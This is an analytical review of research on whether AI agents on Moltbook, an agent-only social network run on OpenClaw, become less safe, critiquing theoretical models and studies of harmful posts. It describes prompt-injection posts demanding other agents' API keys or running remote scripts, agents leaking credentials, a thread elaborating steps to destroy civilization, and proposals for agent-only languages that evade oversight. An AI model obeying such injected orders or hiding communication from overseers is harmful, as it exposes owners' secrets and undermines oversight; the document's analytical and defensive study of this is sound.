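# Do AI agents become less safe when they interact on social networks of their own?

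## Agent-only social networks and the question about safety

An agent-only social network is a website where AI agents post, reply and vote, while humans may only read. The best known is Moltbook, a Reddit-style forum that the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht opened on 28 January 2026 and that Meta bought six weeks later. Many of its agents also work as personal assistants, so an agent that debates consciousness with strangers on the forum may later answer its owner's email with full access to the inbox. If contact with other agents makes an agent less likely to follow its usual rules, the harm could therefore extend beyond the forum. It is hard to determine whether this happens, and whether it gets worse the longer an agent takes part, partly because people use the word "degradation" for several different things.

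### Agents and OpenClaw

A language model by itself takes in text and returns text, and does nothing between requests. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools and instructions. A program sends the model a prompt, and the model returns an action, such as opening a file or fetching a web page. The program carries out the action, adds the result to the prompt and sends the updated prompt back to the model to get the next action. The loop can run for many steps without a human prompting each one.

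Most agents on Moltbook run this loop on OpenClaw, open-source software that the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger first released in November 2025. The owner installs it on a computer and connects it to a model such as Anthropic's Claude or one of OpenAI's GPT models. OpenClaw passes messages from WhatsApp, Telegram, Signal and other apps to the agent, which can answer them, look up context and run programs on the computer. Owners extend it with "skills", folders of written instructions that the agent reads, sometimes with scripts.

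Two OpenClaw agents that run on the same model differ mainly in a few text files, which OpenClaw's *Agent workspace* lists. AGENTS.md holds operating rules. SOUL.md holds the persona, including the character, tone and boundaries the owner sets. MEMORY.md holds facts and decisions worth keeping, and a dated file for each day holds rougher notes. The software loads the rules and persona into the model's context at the start of every session, and adds MEMORY.md in private sessions with the owner. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents*, a guide by researchers who ran such agents, calls these files a "scaffold" because they give a general-purpose model a lasting identity and memory. Unless the owner switches on a sandbox, the agent's tools can also reach files outside the folder where these are kept.

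### How an agent takes part in Moltbook

Agents join Moltbook by installing a skill. *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now* (Willison, 2026) describes how this worked in launch week. The owner sent the agent a link to an instruction file on moltbook.com. The agent downloaded the skill, registered an account through the site's API and sent the owner a "claim" link. The owner then posted a tweet to prove ownership. In February the site added a test meant to keep humans out, a lobster-themed arithmetic puzzle in garbled text that a language model can read faster than a person can.

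After that the agent needs no further invitation, because OpenClaw wakes it on a timer. In the version of April 2026, OpenClaw did this every 30 minutes by default and prompted the agent to read a checklist file, HEARTBEAT.md, and follow it. The Moltbook skill asked agents to add an item to that checklist: if four hours or more have passed since the last visit, fetch the current instructions from moltbook.com and follow them. (Newer versions have dropped the checklist file. According to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration*, the wake-up is now an ordinary scheduled job, still every 30 minutes unless the owner or the model's provider sets another rhythm.)

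In outline, a visit starts when the timer fires and the model receives the checklist along with the rest of the session's contents. The model fetches the site's instructions and requests the latest posts, which enter its prompt as plain text. It then returns a command to post, reply or vote, or it returns nothing. The program sends any command to Moltbook, the agent records the time of the visit, and the loop stops until the timer fires again. Willison pointed out that this routine has a weakness, because whoever controls moltbook.com, whether its owner or a hacker, can send instructions to every agent that follows it.

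Chirper.ai, a network of AI characters, is older than Moltbook, but Moltbook grew much faster. Its front page showed 32,912 agents two days after launch, and more than a million had registered within a week. In early February, however, the security firm Wiz found that 1.5 million registered agents belonged to only about 17,000 human owners. Far fewer agents actually post. *The Moltbook Observatory Archive* (Gautam, Olstad and colleagues, 2026) collected 2.6 million posts by 175,886 agents between 27 January and 14 April. Daily posts peaked at 371,085 on 9 February and then settled at between 12,000 and 35,000, with no visible change after Meta bought the site on 10 March. In June the site reported 2.9 million registered agents, about 207,000 of them with a verified human owner. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026, revised in October) counted over 4 million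 posts and 19 million comments from about 185,000 active agents. Moltbook is still running under Meta's ownership.

Despite these totals, most agents do little there. In the archive of Gautam and colleagues, the median agent posted four times and 28.5% posted exactly once, while the busiest posted 14,165 times. Any claim about the effects of long participation therefore concerns a minority of accounts. It is also uncertain how much the agents decided for themselves. Fortune (2026) reported a security researcher's warning that nobody could verify whether an agent or a person had written a post. Astral Codex Ten's *Best Of Moltbook* noted that owners' prompts probably ranged from letting the agent choose its topic to giving it text to copy.

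### What counts as safety behaviour

Agent-only social networks quickly caused alarm. Center for AI Safety's *Moltbook Exposes Risky AI Behavior* listed posts that proposed a language only agents could read and encrypted channels closed to humans. It also repeated a still unverified story of an agent that locked its owner out of every account. Such posts are hard to interpret as evidence, because an agent that writes a manifesto for machine independence has not yet acted on it and may be imitating science fiction from its training data.

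Safety behaviour is narrower than that. It is what an agent does where harm is possible, and four invented cases give the range:

- Another agent asks in a comment for a working program that steals saved passwords. The agent refuses.
- A thread invites agents to tell funny stories about their humans. The agent has read its owner's email and knows about a medical appointment, and it leaves the appointment out. The default persona file, OpenClaw's *SOUL.md template*, has a line for this case: "Don't leak private things into shared or public spaces."
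- A popular post recommends a clean-up command that would wipe old folders. The owner has set a limit, no deletions without asking, and the agent asks. OpenClaw ships with a similar default, which forbids destructive commands unless somebody explicitly requests them.
- A post that looks like a technical tip ends with an order to any AI reading it to send its access key to a certain address. This is prompt injection: text that an agent reads as data but that contains instructions meant to redirect it. The agent treats the order as part of the post and does not act on it.

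An agent can be safe in one way and unsafe in another. A model that reliably refuses to write malware may still reveal what is in its owner's diary, so a study of leaks is weak evidence about refusals. The number of leaks also depends on how often an agent posts. An agent that never posts leaks nothing, and one that posts fifty times a day may leak more than one that posts rarely, even if it takes more care with each post. The useful measure of safety is therefore the share of risky occasions on which the agent did the unsafe thing.

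### Three claims inside one word

Degradation is a fall in measured safety behaviour caused by taking part in the network. People who say that agents degrade on Moltbook may be making any of three claims. Here, *a* is an agent's rate of unsafe actions when it works alone before joining, *n*(*t*) is its rate on the network after *t* days, and *b* is its rate when tested alone again afterwards.

A level shift is a difference between the social setting and isolation, however long the agent has participated, so *n*(*t*) is higher than *a*, perhaps from the first hour. A trend is a rise in *n*(*t*) as participation continues. A lasting change remains when the agent is tested outside the network, so *b* is higher than *a*.

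Suppose an assistant knows its owner's home address. Testers give it 200 chances to reveal the address in private sessions, then 200 comparable chances in each of four weeks on a network. After it leaves the network, they give it 200 more in private, keeping all its files as they were when it left. These numbers are invented and unrealistically tidy.

| Setting | Openings | Leaks | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
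| Alone, before joining | 200 | 4 | 2% |
| Network, week 1 | 200 | 16 | 8% |
| Network, week 2 | 200 | 16 | 8% |
| Network, week 3 | 200 | 16 | 8% |
| Network, week 4 | 200 | 16 | 8% |
| Alone, after leaving | 200 | 4 | 2% |

The level shift is real and it is serious: the agent leaks four times as often in company, 64 times in a month when its private rate would have predicted 16. But there is no trend, since week four looks like week one, and no lasting change, since the agent goes back to 2% as soon as it leaves. A headline saying that the network quadruples leaks would be true. One saying that the network is gradually corrupting the agent would be false, on the same data. (Real counts would scatter by chance, so real comparisons need statistical tests.)

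Other combinations are also possible. Weekly counts of 16, 22, 30 and 40 would be a trend, but the count in the final private test could still be 4. Or the agent might save a bad rule to its notes on the first afternoon, leak at a steady 8% all month and continue at 8% after leaving, which would be a lasting change without a trend. An owner facing a pure level shift can withhold private data during visits. Withholding data doesn't repair the damage already done by a lasting change, so the owner then has to find out what changed and undo it.

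Some level shifts would have ordinary explanations. The April 2026 documentation for OpenClaw suggested ways to make wake-ups cheaper, including using a smaller model and loading only the checklist file. An owner who followed that advice would have sent an agent to Moltbook with a weaker model and without its persona file, which contained the line about private things. Such an agent might well behave worse there than in its owner's private chat, even if the other agents had no influence on it.

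A site's overall rate of unsafe posts can rise even if no single agent changes, as long as careful agents leave and reckless ones stay. This could be happening on Moltbook, where more than a quarter of posting accounts were active only once. Only comparing the same agents' early and late posts can rule it out.

### Where a change could be stored

If an agent behaves differently after a month on a network, at least one of four parts of the system must have changed.

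The current context is the text in front of the model at a given moment, including its instructions, the conversation so far and the posts it has just fetched. This context alone can produce a level shift. It is temporary, but it can carry over into the agent's other work. By default, the April version of OpenClaw ran its wake-ups in the agent's main session, the same conversation in which the owner gave it tasks. A post that the agent read at three o'clock could therefore still be in the prompt when the owner asked for something at four. Owners could choose a fresh session for each wake-up instead.

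Persistent memory, the notes that an agent keeps and rereads from one session to the next, outlasts the context. OpenClaw's *Memory overview* says that the model remembers only what is saved to disk and that "there is no hidden state". Anyone investigating a change in the agent can therefore open the files and read them. But once a sentence like "everyone here agrees that sharing configuration files is fine" is in the notes, the agent can reread it the next day and treat it as something it already knows.

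OpenClaw's developers have since narrowed this route. Under the July 2026 design described in OpenClaw's *Memory architecture*, the software labels each memory by origin and does not automatically promote material from web pages or scheduled wake-ups into long-term memory. The same page describes a remaining gap. In a turn that the owner starts, the software labels content by who asked for it rather than where it came from, so if an owner types "what's new on Moltbook?", the agent's summary of strangers' posts counts as trusted material. The agents that filled Moltbook in its first months also predate this design.

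The persona file is a third place, and a change there probably matters more than a stray note because every normal session starts with it. Agents can edit the file, and in the default SOUL.md they read that it is "yours to evolve" and that they should tell the owner about any change. An agent that edited the file after a week of forum arguments about autonomy could add a new boundary for itself or delete an old one.

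The last component is the model's weights, the billions of numbers set in training that determine how it responds to text. Reading Moltbook posts does not by itself change them, so if the owner restores the agent's original memory and persona files and opens a fresh session with the same model, nothing from the network remains in the agent. Training does change the weights, and agents' posts can become training data. Gautam and colleagues, for example, published their archive under a licence that lets anyone use it. An owner or provider can also switch the agent to a newer model while it is using the network. The agent then keeps its name, notes and account, but its behaviour changes for reasons unconnected with the network.

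## Theoretical arguments that agent societies drift away from safe behaviour

The most ambitious argument that agent societies become unsafe is about models that retrain on their own output, which changes their weights. *The Devil Behind Moltbook* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), published in February within weeks of Moltbook's launch, argues that no society of such agents can keep improving itself, stay cut off from humans and remain safe all at once. Researchers who study crowds with the tools of physics have developed a separate line of theory that doesn't assume retraining. They derive bad group behaviour from agents' tendency to side with the majority, which is closer to what could happen on Moltbook.

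### The argument from a closed loop

Wang and colleagues imagine a reference distribution, π*, that gives every possible text the probability it would have if an agent met human safety standards exactly. Nearly all of its probability lies on a set of safe texts. Nobody can write π* down or draw samples from it, so it serves only as a point of comparison. They measure how unsafe a society has become by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between π* and the society's actual output. The divergence is zero when the two distributions match and grows as the society gives too little probability to texts that π* makes likely.

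In each round, the agents jointly generate *N* texts, which they may filter by their own criteria. Every agent then adjusts its weights to make those texts as probable as possible, and the next round begins. Under the isolation condition, the agents' next state does not depend on π* once their present state is fixed. They receive no human corrections or outside data, so their only information about human standards is what their original training left in the weights.

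Under that condition the process is a Markov chain, a sequence in which each state depends only on the one before it:

π* → original agents → their texts → retrained agents → new texts → …

The data processing inequality, a standard theorem of information theory, applies to every such chain. It concerns mutual information, *I*, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Here one can picture an observer who doesn't know which standards humans hold and tries to work them out by inspecting the agents. The theorem gives

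*I*(π*; agents in round *t* + 1) ≤ *I*(π*; agents in round *t*).

A photocopy of a photocopy cannot contain detail that the first copy lost.

Wang and colleagues conclude that information about safety constraints "inevitably decays", but this does not follow from their bound, which uses "less than or equal to". A society whose agents stop changing, or change only in ways unrelated to safety, keeps all the information it started with. In September, the same lead authors derived the same bound for self-training models in *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), but were more careful, writing that generation and training "can only preserve or reduce" the information. They added that the bound does not determine when the information runs out or what state the model is in afterwards, though they still cited the Moltbook paper as showing a gradual loss of safety.

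*MAGE* (2026), a paper on agents that learn through a shared store of knowledge, proves that information about the right answers never decreases from one round to the next, as long as the store keeps all its worked examples. Each new store contains the old one, so anything that could be learned from the old store can still be learned from the new. The same reasoning applies to an agent that never overwrites its original persona file, but it fails once a clean-up routine starts deleting things.

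A deeper problem with the inequality is that even a proven loss of information about safety would not establish a loss of safety. An agent that always did the exact opposite of what human standards require would have the highest possible mutual information with those standards, because an observer could reconstruct them perfectly from its behaviour. An agent that met every request with the same apology would carry no information about the standards, but it would do no harm beyond being useless.

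### What finite samples do to rare behaviour

To get from "cannot rise" to "falls", Wang and colleagues turn to sampling. If a behaviour has probability *p*, the chance that *N* independently drawn texts contain no example of it is (1 − *p*)^*N*. With 1,000 texts per round, this gives:

| Probability of the behaviour | Expected examples | Chance of no example |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10 | 0.004% |
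| 0.001 | 1 | 37% |
| 0.0001 | 0.1 | 90% |

This matters for safety because some important safe behaviours are rarely needed and so rarely appear. An agent may refuse every request for malware, but if only one conversation in ten thousand contains such a request, only one in ten thousand will contain a refusal of it. Nine rounds out of ten will then contain no such refusal to learn from.

The proof also needs a premise that Wang and colleagues call the locality of maintenance, because absence from a round's texts doesn't by itself make a behaviour disappear. They assume that if a round's texts contain nothing in the neighbourhood of a behaviour, retraining cuts its probability on average by at least a fixed fraction, apart from a remainder term. A rare safe behaviour therefore fades over many such rounds. Its probability moves either to unsafe texts or to other, more common safe texts, and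 both shifts increase the divergence from π*.

The whole result depends on this assumption, and in particular on how large a neighbourhood is. That is an empirical question about how far training generalises, and the theorem assumes an answer to it. Suppose there are 200 kinds of dangerous request and that refusals of each kind have probability 0.0001. Together they make up 2% of all texts, and a sample of 1,000 will contain no refusal at all about twice in a billion rounds. No refusal will therefore go without support for long if refusing to write malware also helps to maintain the refusal to explain a bomb, but most refusals are in danger if each needs examples of its own. A language model stores all its behaviour in the same weights, so some spillover seems likely. Spillover could also do harm, if texts full of compliance weaken refusals that they never mention.

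The assumption also covers only the rounds in which the behaviour is missing from the sample, and in other rounds the behaviour may become more common. For example, if a learner simply copies the frequencies in its sample, a behaviour with probability 0.001 drops to zero in 37% of cases and rises to 0.00158 on average in the other 63%, so its overall average is still 0.001. Such a learner does lose variety, because a behaviour that has reached zero cannot come back. But each behaviour's chance of being the one that eventually remains equals its starting share. If 98% of the society's output is safe at the start, the society has a 98% chance of ending up entirely safe in the long run. Rare unsafe behaviours drop out of small samples as easily as rare safe ones, and the proof gives no reason why safe behaviours should be lost more often.

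Divergence can also rise without any harm. Agents that come to refuse every dangerous request with the same sentence have moved away from π*, which allows many phrasings, but they have done nothing unsafe.

The sampling argument is based on a real phenomenon called model collapse, in which models trained on the output of earlier models lose rare content first. But collapse depends on how people run the training loop. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, found that error kept growing when each round's synthetic data replaced the old data, but soon levelled off when the new data accumulated alongside the original human data. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) treats repeated training as a random walk of the model's parameters and examines how many samples each round needs to prevent collapse. *ForTIFAI* (2025) describes a training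 rule that slows the loss of rare content even in a fully closed loop, with no outside data, by giving extra weight to words the model is unsure of.

The Moltbook paper's formal conclusion is also weaker than its presentation. Wang and colleagues put "always vanishing" in the subtitle and "impossible" in the abstract. Their corollary is that isolated self-training "typically" moves towards degradation if parts of the safe set have already become so rare that samples often miss them. That is plausible as a warning about closed training loops, but it does not prove impossibility.

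### Why the theorem does not describe Moltbook

Moltbook lacks both features that the theorem requires, although Wang and colleagues call it "a representative closed multi-agent ecosystem". Agents there do not retrain on one another's posts, so the step that is supposed to erode rare behaviour does not occur. An agent's saved notes might play a similar role, but the theorem defines the society's state by model parameters alone.

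Moltbook is not isolated from humans either, since owners write the persona files, companies replace the models, and people prompt individual posts. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) tried to estimate how often people prompt posts. An agent that posts only when its timer wakes it should post at fairly regular intervals, while a human can prompt it at any time. For each agent, Li therefore divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by the mean gap. Among 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% had a ratio below 0.5, which Li took as a sign of autonomy, and 54.8% had a ratio above 1, taken as a sign of human influence.

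Timing is a rough proxy for human involvement. An agent that wakes every four hours but doesn't always post will also look irregular, and Li found no association between irregular timing and promotional or task-like wording. The 54.8% figure could therefore be quite inaccurate, but this hardly matters for the isolation condition, because that condition allows no human correction.

### Six Moltbook episodes

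Wang and colleagues support the theorem with six episodes from Moltbook, which they read as symptoms of decay. Each episode is a single thread or story, and some do not show unsafe behaviour. The paper gives no count of comparable threads and does not report how the same agents behaved earlier or elsewhere, so none of the episodes can show that agents came to behave less safely. Its only measurements come from a 20-round experiment on small self-updating systems, separate from Moltbook.

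The clearest example is a thread about a leaked credential, which Wang and colleagues classify as a "collusion attack". An agent posted what looked like an OpenAI API key, a secret code that lets software use a paid account, with a joke about dropping the humans' keys. The agents that replied warned others not to use the key and advised replacing it immediately, as a company's security team would have. Wang and colleagues report this but see collusion in the surrounding banter, which included a reference to "hunter2", an old internet joke about a user tricked into typing his password into a chat. They think the repliers made leaking look normal by playing along. The repliers may have done so a little, but if the key was real, one agent in that thread behaved unsafely and the ones that answered it behaved well.

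A thread titled "Destruction of Human Civilization" is better evidence. The first agent set out steps for doing this. Later agents did not object, and some described the exercise as hypothetical analysis and added details. This was unsafe behaviour if any of those details were usable. Wang and colleagues call it "safety drift" and argue that the growing conversation gradually outweighs the rules the model learned in training. But the agents might have joined in on the first reply, so testing this explanation would mean giving the same agents the same request with and without the thread above it.

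The other episodes are mostly talk. Agents applauded a post called "Wake the Machine" that urged AI autonomy, and others joined Crustafarianism, a lobster-themed religion that Wang and colleagues describe as a shared hallucination, although it looks much like role-play. Li traced such religious and anti-human content overwhelmingly to agents with signs of human prompting, and found that none of six viral phenomena began with a clearly autonomous agent, though this finding tells us less about the agents that replied. In another thread, a bot answered a call to overthrow humanity by repeating the same compliment about "insightful architecture". Wang and colleagues interpret this as a collapse of language, but a script that posts canned comments would produce the same repetition, and Li found that four accounts had at one point written 32% of all comments on the site. In the last episode, an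 agent proposed a compressed language of 256 logical symbols and others offered improvements. Such a language would make human oversight harder if agents adopted it widely.

### Majority pull against built-in bias

A group of agents can also become less safe without any change to the models in it. Language models tend to agree with what most others appear to think. *Conformity and Social Impact on AI Agents* (Bellina, De Marzo and Garcia, 2026) found this tendency by adapting classic visual experiments on human conformity. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, May 2026) developed it into a quantitative theory.

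Their basic experiment uses 50 copies of one model, each of which holds one of two opinions. At every step a program picks an agent at random, shows it the opinions of the other 49 under made-up names, and asks which opinion it supports. The agents have no memory, and the prompt doesn't include the agent's own previous answer. The team ran this kind of test with nine models and 100 opinion pairs, from gun control versus gun rights to pizza versus pasta.

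Let *m* be the share of agents holding the first opinion minus the share holding the second, so that *m* runs from −1 to 1. For almost all models and pairs, the probability that an agent chooses the first opinion fits one formula:

*P*(*m*) = ½ [1 + tanh(*β*(*m* + *h*))]

The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1. *β* measures how strongly the majority influences the model, and *h* is the model's built-in bias, which is positive if it favours the first opinion. Physicists use the same formula for a magnet, in which each atom tends to line up with both its neighbours and an outside field.

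In an invented example with *β* = 2 and *h* = 0.1, an agent in an evenly divided group mildly prefers the first opinion, picking it 60% of the time. When 45 of 50 agents hold the second opinion, it picks the first only 6% of the time. A group that starts evenly divided therefore moves to the first opinion. But a group that starts with clearly more than 60% of its members holding the second opinion will usually move further that way and settle with about 48 of 50 holding it, even though they would mildly prefer the first without the others' influence. With *h* = 0.3, the group moves to the first opinion from any start.

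In general a group can get stuck only if *β* is greater than 1 and the bias is smaller than a limit:

|*h*| < √(1 − 1/*β*) − (1/*β*) artanh √(1 − 1/*β*)

For *β* = 2 the limit is about 0.27. Physicists call the stuck states metastable because a chance fluctuation could free the group, but this may take an extremely long time.

The experiments confirmed this. With Google's Gemma 3 27B and the pair "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification", groups that started evenly divided always moved to self-identification. When 70% of agents started on the side of biological sex classification, the runs split between the two outcomes, and when 90% did, nearly all the runs stayed there. For renewable energy against fossil fuels, the same model always returned to renewables. More than 60% of the opinion pairs fell in the region where Gemma could get stuck, compared with about 60% for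 a small Gemini model and 30% for a small GPT-5 model. To test the boundary directly, De Marzo and colleagues started groups with 95% of agents on the disfavoured side, using 20 random pairs per model. The formula correctly separated the groups that stayed there from those that recovered.

The theory also predicts tipping points when someone adds stubborn agents, which never change their opinion. In the invented example, adding 15 of them to 50 ordinary agents is enough to move the group to the opinion it disfavours, and the group stays there after the 15 leave. In the real experiment, 35 stubborn agents had the same lasting effect on Gemma for the gender pair. For the energy pair, even 225 shifted the group only while they were present. De Marzo and colleagues report that for some pairs, fewer than 10% stubborn agents is enough. They also point out that an agent reacts to the majority it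 *sees*, so a few accounts that post constantly can look like the majority.

All this is much better supported than the closed-loop theorem, but "misalignment" in the title means only that a group has settled against its own natural lean, whatever that lean is. A group of pizza-leaning agents stuck on pasta counts as misaligned. The experiments don't test whether agents leak secrets or refuse harmful requests. A well-trained model's bias against handing out its owner's password may be so strong that no majority could trap it, as with renewable energy. The setting probably also exaggerates the pull of the majority, because the agents have no task or persona and see only a list of other agents' opinions.

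Rewording the prompt moved some pairs across the boundary, but the S-shape held for all five prompts the team tried. The effect of group size is less settled. In tests with up to 500 agents, the pull of the majority stayed level or grew slightly and the bias tended to shrink, which would make large groups easier to trap. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) cites other work which found that agents who can see the whole group stop reaching agreement above a certain group size.

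### Conventions and committed minorities

On a real forum, an agent sees the opinions of only a few others at a time and may remember those it has met. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025) studied that case with a naming game. In each round, two agents paired at random from a group of usually 24 each choose a name from a list. Both gain 100 points if the names match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent sees its last five rounds, and the prompt doesn't mention a wider population. The whole group still soon settled on one name, within about 15 rounds per agent for three of the four models.

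The groups also showed preferences that their members lacked. With no history, Llama 3.1 70B chose the letter M over Q in 5,079 of 10,000 trials, which is statistically indistinguishable from chance. Yet all 40 groups of these agents converged on M. The bias came from how the model responded to mixed experience. After two failed rounds, it was more likely to end up on M than on Q, so a safety test of single agents would have missed the bias.

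Flint and colleagues later extended the game to eleven word pairs and found that interaction could strengthen a model's preference, create one or reverse it, depending on group size. For one pair, groups of three GPT-4o agents agreed on the favoured word 60% of the time, and groups of 1,000 always did. Flint and colleagues say this "misalignment" is internal to the game and does not directly correspond to a conflict with human values.

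To see whether a settled convention could fall, Ashery and colleagues added committed agents that used the rival name every time. The others switched once there were enough of them, but "enough" varied enormously:

| Model | Agents in group | Needed to overturn the weaker name | Needed to overturn the stronger name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48 | 1 | 6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 0 | 10 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 | 5 |
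| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 11 | 16 |

The range is 2% to 67%, and 67% is a majority. The 2% figure represents one agent among 48 and comes from three runs in which agents remembered three rounds instead of five. The zero means that the group abandoned the weaker name without outside pressure.

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, objected that the models may have recognised a well-known game from their training data and reproduced its known outcome. The original team replied the same year that contamination alone cannot explain the results. The original experiments give this reply some support, because groups also converged with biased results when the names were random six-character strings, and the agents could not have learned from a textbook which string to pick.

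The experiment's larger limitation for safety is that the choice of letter doesn't matter in itself. Agents earn points for matching and both letters are equally good, so an agent loses nothing by switching once the others have switched. A norm such as "post your configuration files" would have to overcome whatever training the model has against it, and Moltbook agents don't lose points for disagreeing. Ashery and colleagues list sensitive social norms as a subject for future work.

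### Results that would refute each theory

The closed-loop theory implies that models should lose more of their rare safe behaviours the longer the loop runs, and that the loss should last because it is in the weights. Researchers could test this by retraining models on their own output for many rounds and giving them the same dangerous requests after each round. If rare refusals survive long stretches in which no training text resembles them, the locality assumption is wrong. If rare unsafe behaviours disappear just as fast, the loop reduces variety in general and has no particular tendency to reduce safety. A run that shows no decline would refute very little, because the theorem has no time scale and a defender of the theory can always expect the decline to start later.

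Data from Moltbook cannot confirm or refute the theorem, because the agents there do not retrain. The looser claim that the community is becoming uniform can be tested, and *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) found evidence against it. The average content of posts stabilized quickly, but the posts stayed diverse.

The conformity theory implies a level shift whose size depends on the majority an agent sees, possibly with a sudden jump when a group tips, followed by a plateau. It implies no lasting change in the agent, because an agent that leaves the group and answers alone returns to its built-in bias. (The model leaves out memory, though, and an agent with persistent memory might keep the majority's view in its notes.) The theory can be tested on safety choices. Experimenters could replace the two opinions with a choice such as whether to include an owner's home address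 in a post, and show an agent invented majorities of different sizes. They could then fit *β* and *h* to its answers to predict whether a group could get stuck and how many stubborn agents it would take to tip it. If *β* were below 1, agents might still conform to the majority on that choice, but no group could get stuck. If a group recovered when the formula predicted it would stay stuck, the theory would be wrong about safety choices, even if it works well for opinions.

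The naming game results suggest instead that a settled convention lasts until committed agents arrive, although Llama 3.1's weaker name was an exception. They would therefore not explain a steady rise in unsafe posts on a network without such agents. Researchers could test for tipping points by letting a group form a habit of removing private details from posts, then adding agents that always include them. The habit should hold until the number of added agents reaches a threshold, which differs between models, and then break. If the habit weakens in proportion to the number of newcomers, or holds even when they are the majority, the naming game results do not carry over.

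Both social theories apply equally to safe and unsafe behaviour. If most agents in a group already remove private details, the same social influence should make a careless newcomer more careful.

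## What Moltbook's public record shows about unsafe posts and replies

Moltbook's posts are public, and several research teams downloaded them in the site's first weeks to count the harmful ones. Their estimates of the harmful share of content range from 3% to 28%, and much of that spread comes from how they counted. A more basic limit is that the record contains what accounts posted but not what agents did on their owners' computers after reading it. Researchers can also rarely tell from it whether an agent, an owner or a script wrote a given post.

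### What the harmful posts look like

Many harmful posts are attempts to get other agents to do something. In *When Agents Talk* (2026), 10a Labs sorted the malicious posts it found into 74 classes. One post offered free access to a Claude model to any agent that sent its requests through an unknown server, whose operator could then read every prompt. Another gave a one-line command for joining a "hospital". The command ran whatever script the author had put on a remote machine. A third was a request for other agents' secret API keys. In *Humans welcome to observe* (2026), Jiang, Zhang and colleagues reproduce a fake system alert ordering agents to publish their stored keys within ten minutes or lose their connection permanently.

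Some accounts also posted what looked like their own credentials. Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026) found 572 strings in the format of API keys, posted by 101 agents, in *Agents in the Wild*. *The Moltbook Files* (2026) reports password-like strings and recovery phrases for cryptocurrency wallets. A string in the right format may be expired or invented, so these are only possible leaks.

### Why the percentages differ

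Three other studies counted risky content in different ways. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) covered the longest period, 40 days. *Behind the Prompt* (2026) examined about half of all posts from the first 12 days. *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* (Manik and Wang, 2026) looked for instructions, whether or not they were harmful.

| Study | Sample | Method | What counted | Share |
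|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | 44,376 posts, up to 31 January | Language model | Toxic, manipulative or malicious | 18.6% |
| *When Agents Talk* | 228,684 posts, 28 January to 13 February | Language model | Toxic, manipulative or malicious | 18.3% |
| Zerhoudi and colleagues | 2.49 million posts and comments, 27 January to 9 March | Similarity to already labelled posts | Toxic, manipulative or malicious | 27.6% |
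| *Behind the Prompt* | 370,737 posts, first 12 days | Automatic classifier | "Adversarial content" | 12.8% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 483,065 posts and comments, 28 January to 5 February | Keyword patterns | Seven types of attack | 3.3% |
| Manik and Wang | 39,026 posts, first days of the site | Word list | Any word that prompts action | 18.4% |

Three of these figures are close to 18%, but the one from Manik and Wang does not measure harm, so it does not support the other two. They count a post as "action-inducing" if it contains any word from a list that includes "do", "use", "run" and "should". A recipe would qualify, as would a warning that agents should never share their keys.

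The other two figures do measure harm, with nearly the same categories. "Toxic" covers insults and harassment, "manipulative" covers appeals to fear and demands for obedience, and "malicious" covers scams, theft of secrets and similar abuse. Both teams used a language model to label each post. Jiang and colleagues first had two people label 381 posts, and GPT-5.2 matched their labels 92% of the time. 10a Labs checked about 400 of its model's labels and had an expert review the posts flagged as malicious. Its reviewers disagreed with the model most often about manipulation. *When Agents Talk* warns that this category may capture too much. Manipulation makes up 70% of the harmful posts in that study, so the total depends mainly on the least reliable label.

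Even these two totals agree partly by coincidence. On 31 January two accounts, Hackerclaw and thehackerman, posted 7,179 spam messages, 4,999 of them within a single minute. Most repeated a slogan that ended "AI Agents United – No more humans". 10a Labs thinks one operator probably controlled both accounts. Jiang and colleagues' sample ends that night, so the spam strongly affects its harmful share. The hour of the main burst contains 4,995 of the sample's 8,244 harmful posts, including 86% of the toxic ones. Without that hour, the harmful share falls from 18.6% to about 9%. The sample in *When Agents Talk* is five times as large, and removing all the spam from it lowers the harmful share only to about 16%.

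The flood also distorts the results by topic. Jiang and colleagues labelled 93% of technology posts safe but only 40% of political ones, and found 30% of general opinion posts toxic. But at least three quarters of those toxic opinion posts fall in the flood hour, so the 30% figure mostly reflects one operator's slogan. Economic posts had the highest malicious share, 6.3%, and scams were most common where agents discussed money. This result is more reliable because the flood hour contains only 33 malicious posts in total.

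Jiang and colleagues also found that busier hours were more harmful, with a correlation of 0.77, and compared this to people losing their individual judgement in a crowd. But the quietest hours came mainly before 30 January, when only 217 agents had posted or created a community. By the end of the next day, 12,684 had. The correlation therefore largely reflects a difference between the first few hundred agents and the thousands that followed, which could exist without a crowd effect.

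The highest total, from Zerhoudi and colleagues, is hard to trust. They converted each post or comment into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then gave it the label of the nearest cluster among the posts that Jiang and colleagues had labelled. They say two human annotators labelled those posts, but the humans labelled only 381 and GPT-5.2 labelled the rest. Most of the toxic examples came from the flood, so a "toxic" label may partly mean that a text resembles Hackerclaw's slogan. Using the same categories, Zerhoudi and colleagues classed 48% of economic content as malicious, compared with 6% for Jiang and colleagues. Some of that eightfold difference may be real, since the later sample runs five weeks longer and includes comments, but the method probably accounts for much of it.

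Zhang and colleagues report the lowest total because they searched for particular kinds of attack. The much higher figure in their abstract, 28.7%, is the share of posts that touch on a safety-related theme, including posts about consciousness and advice on defending against malware.

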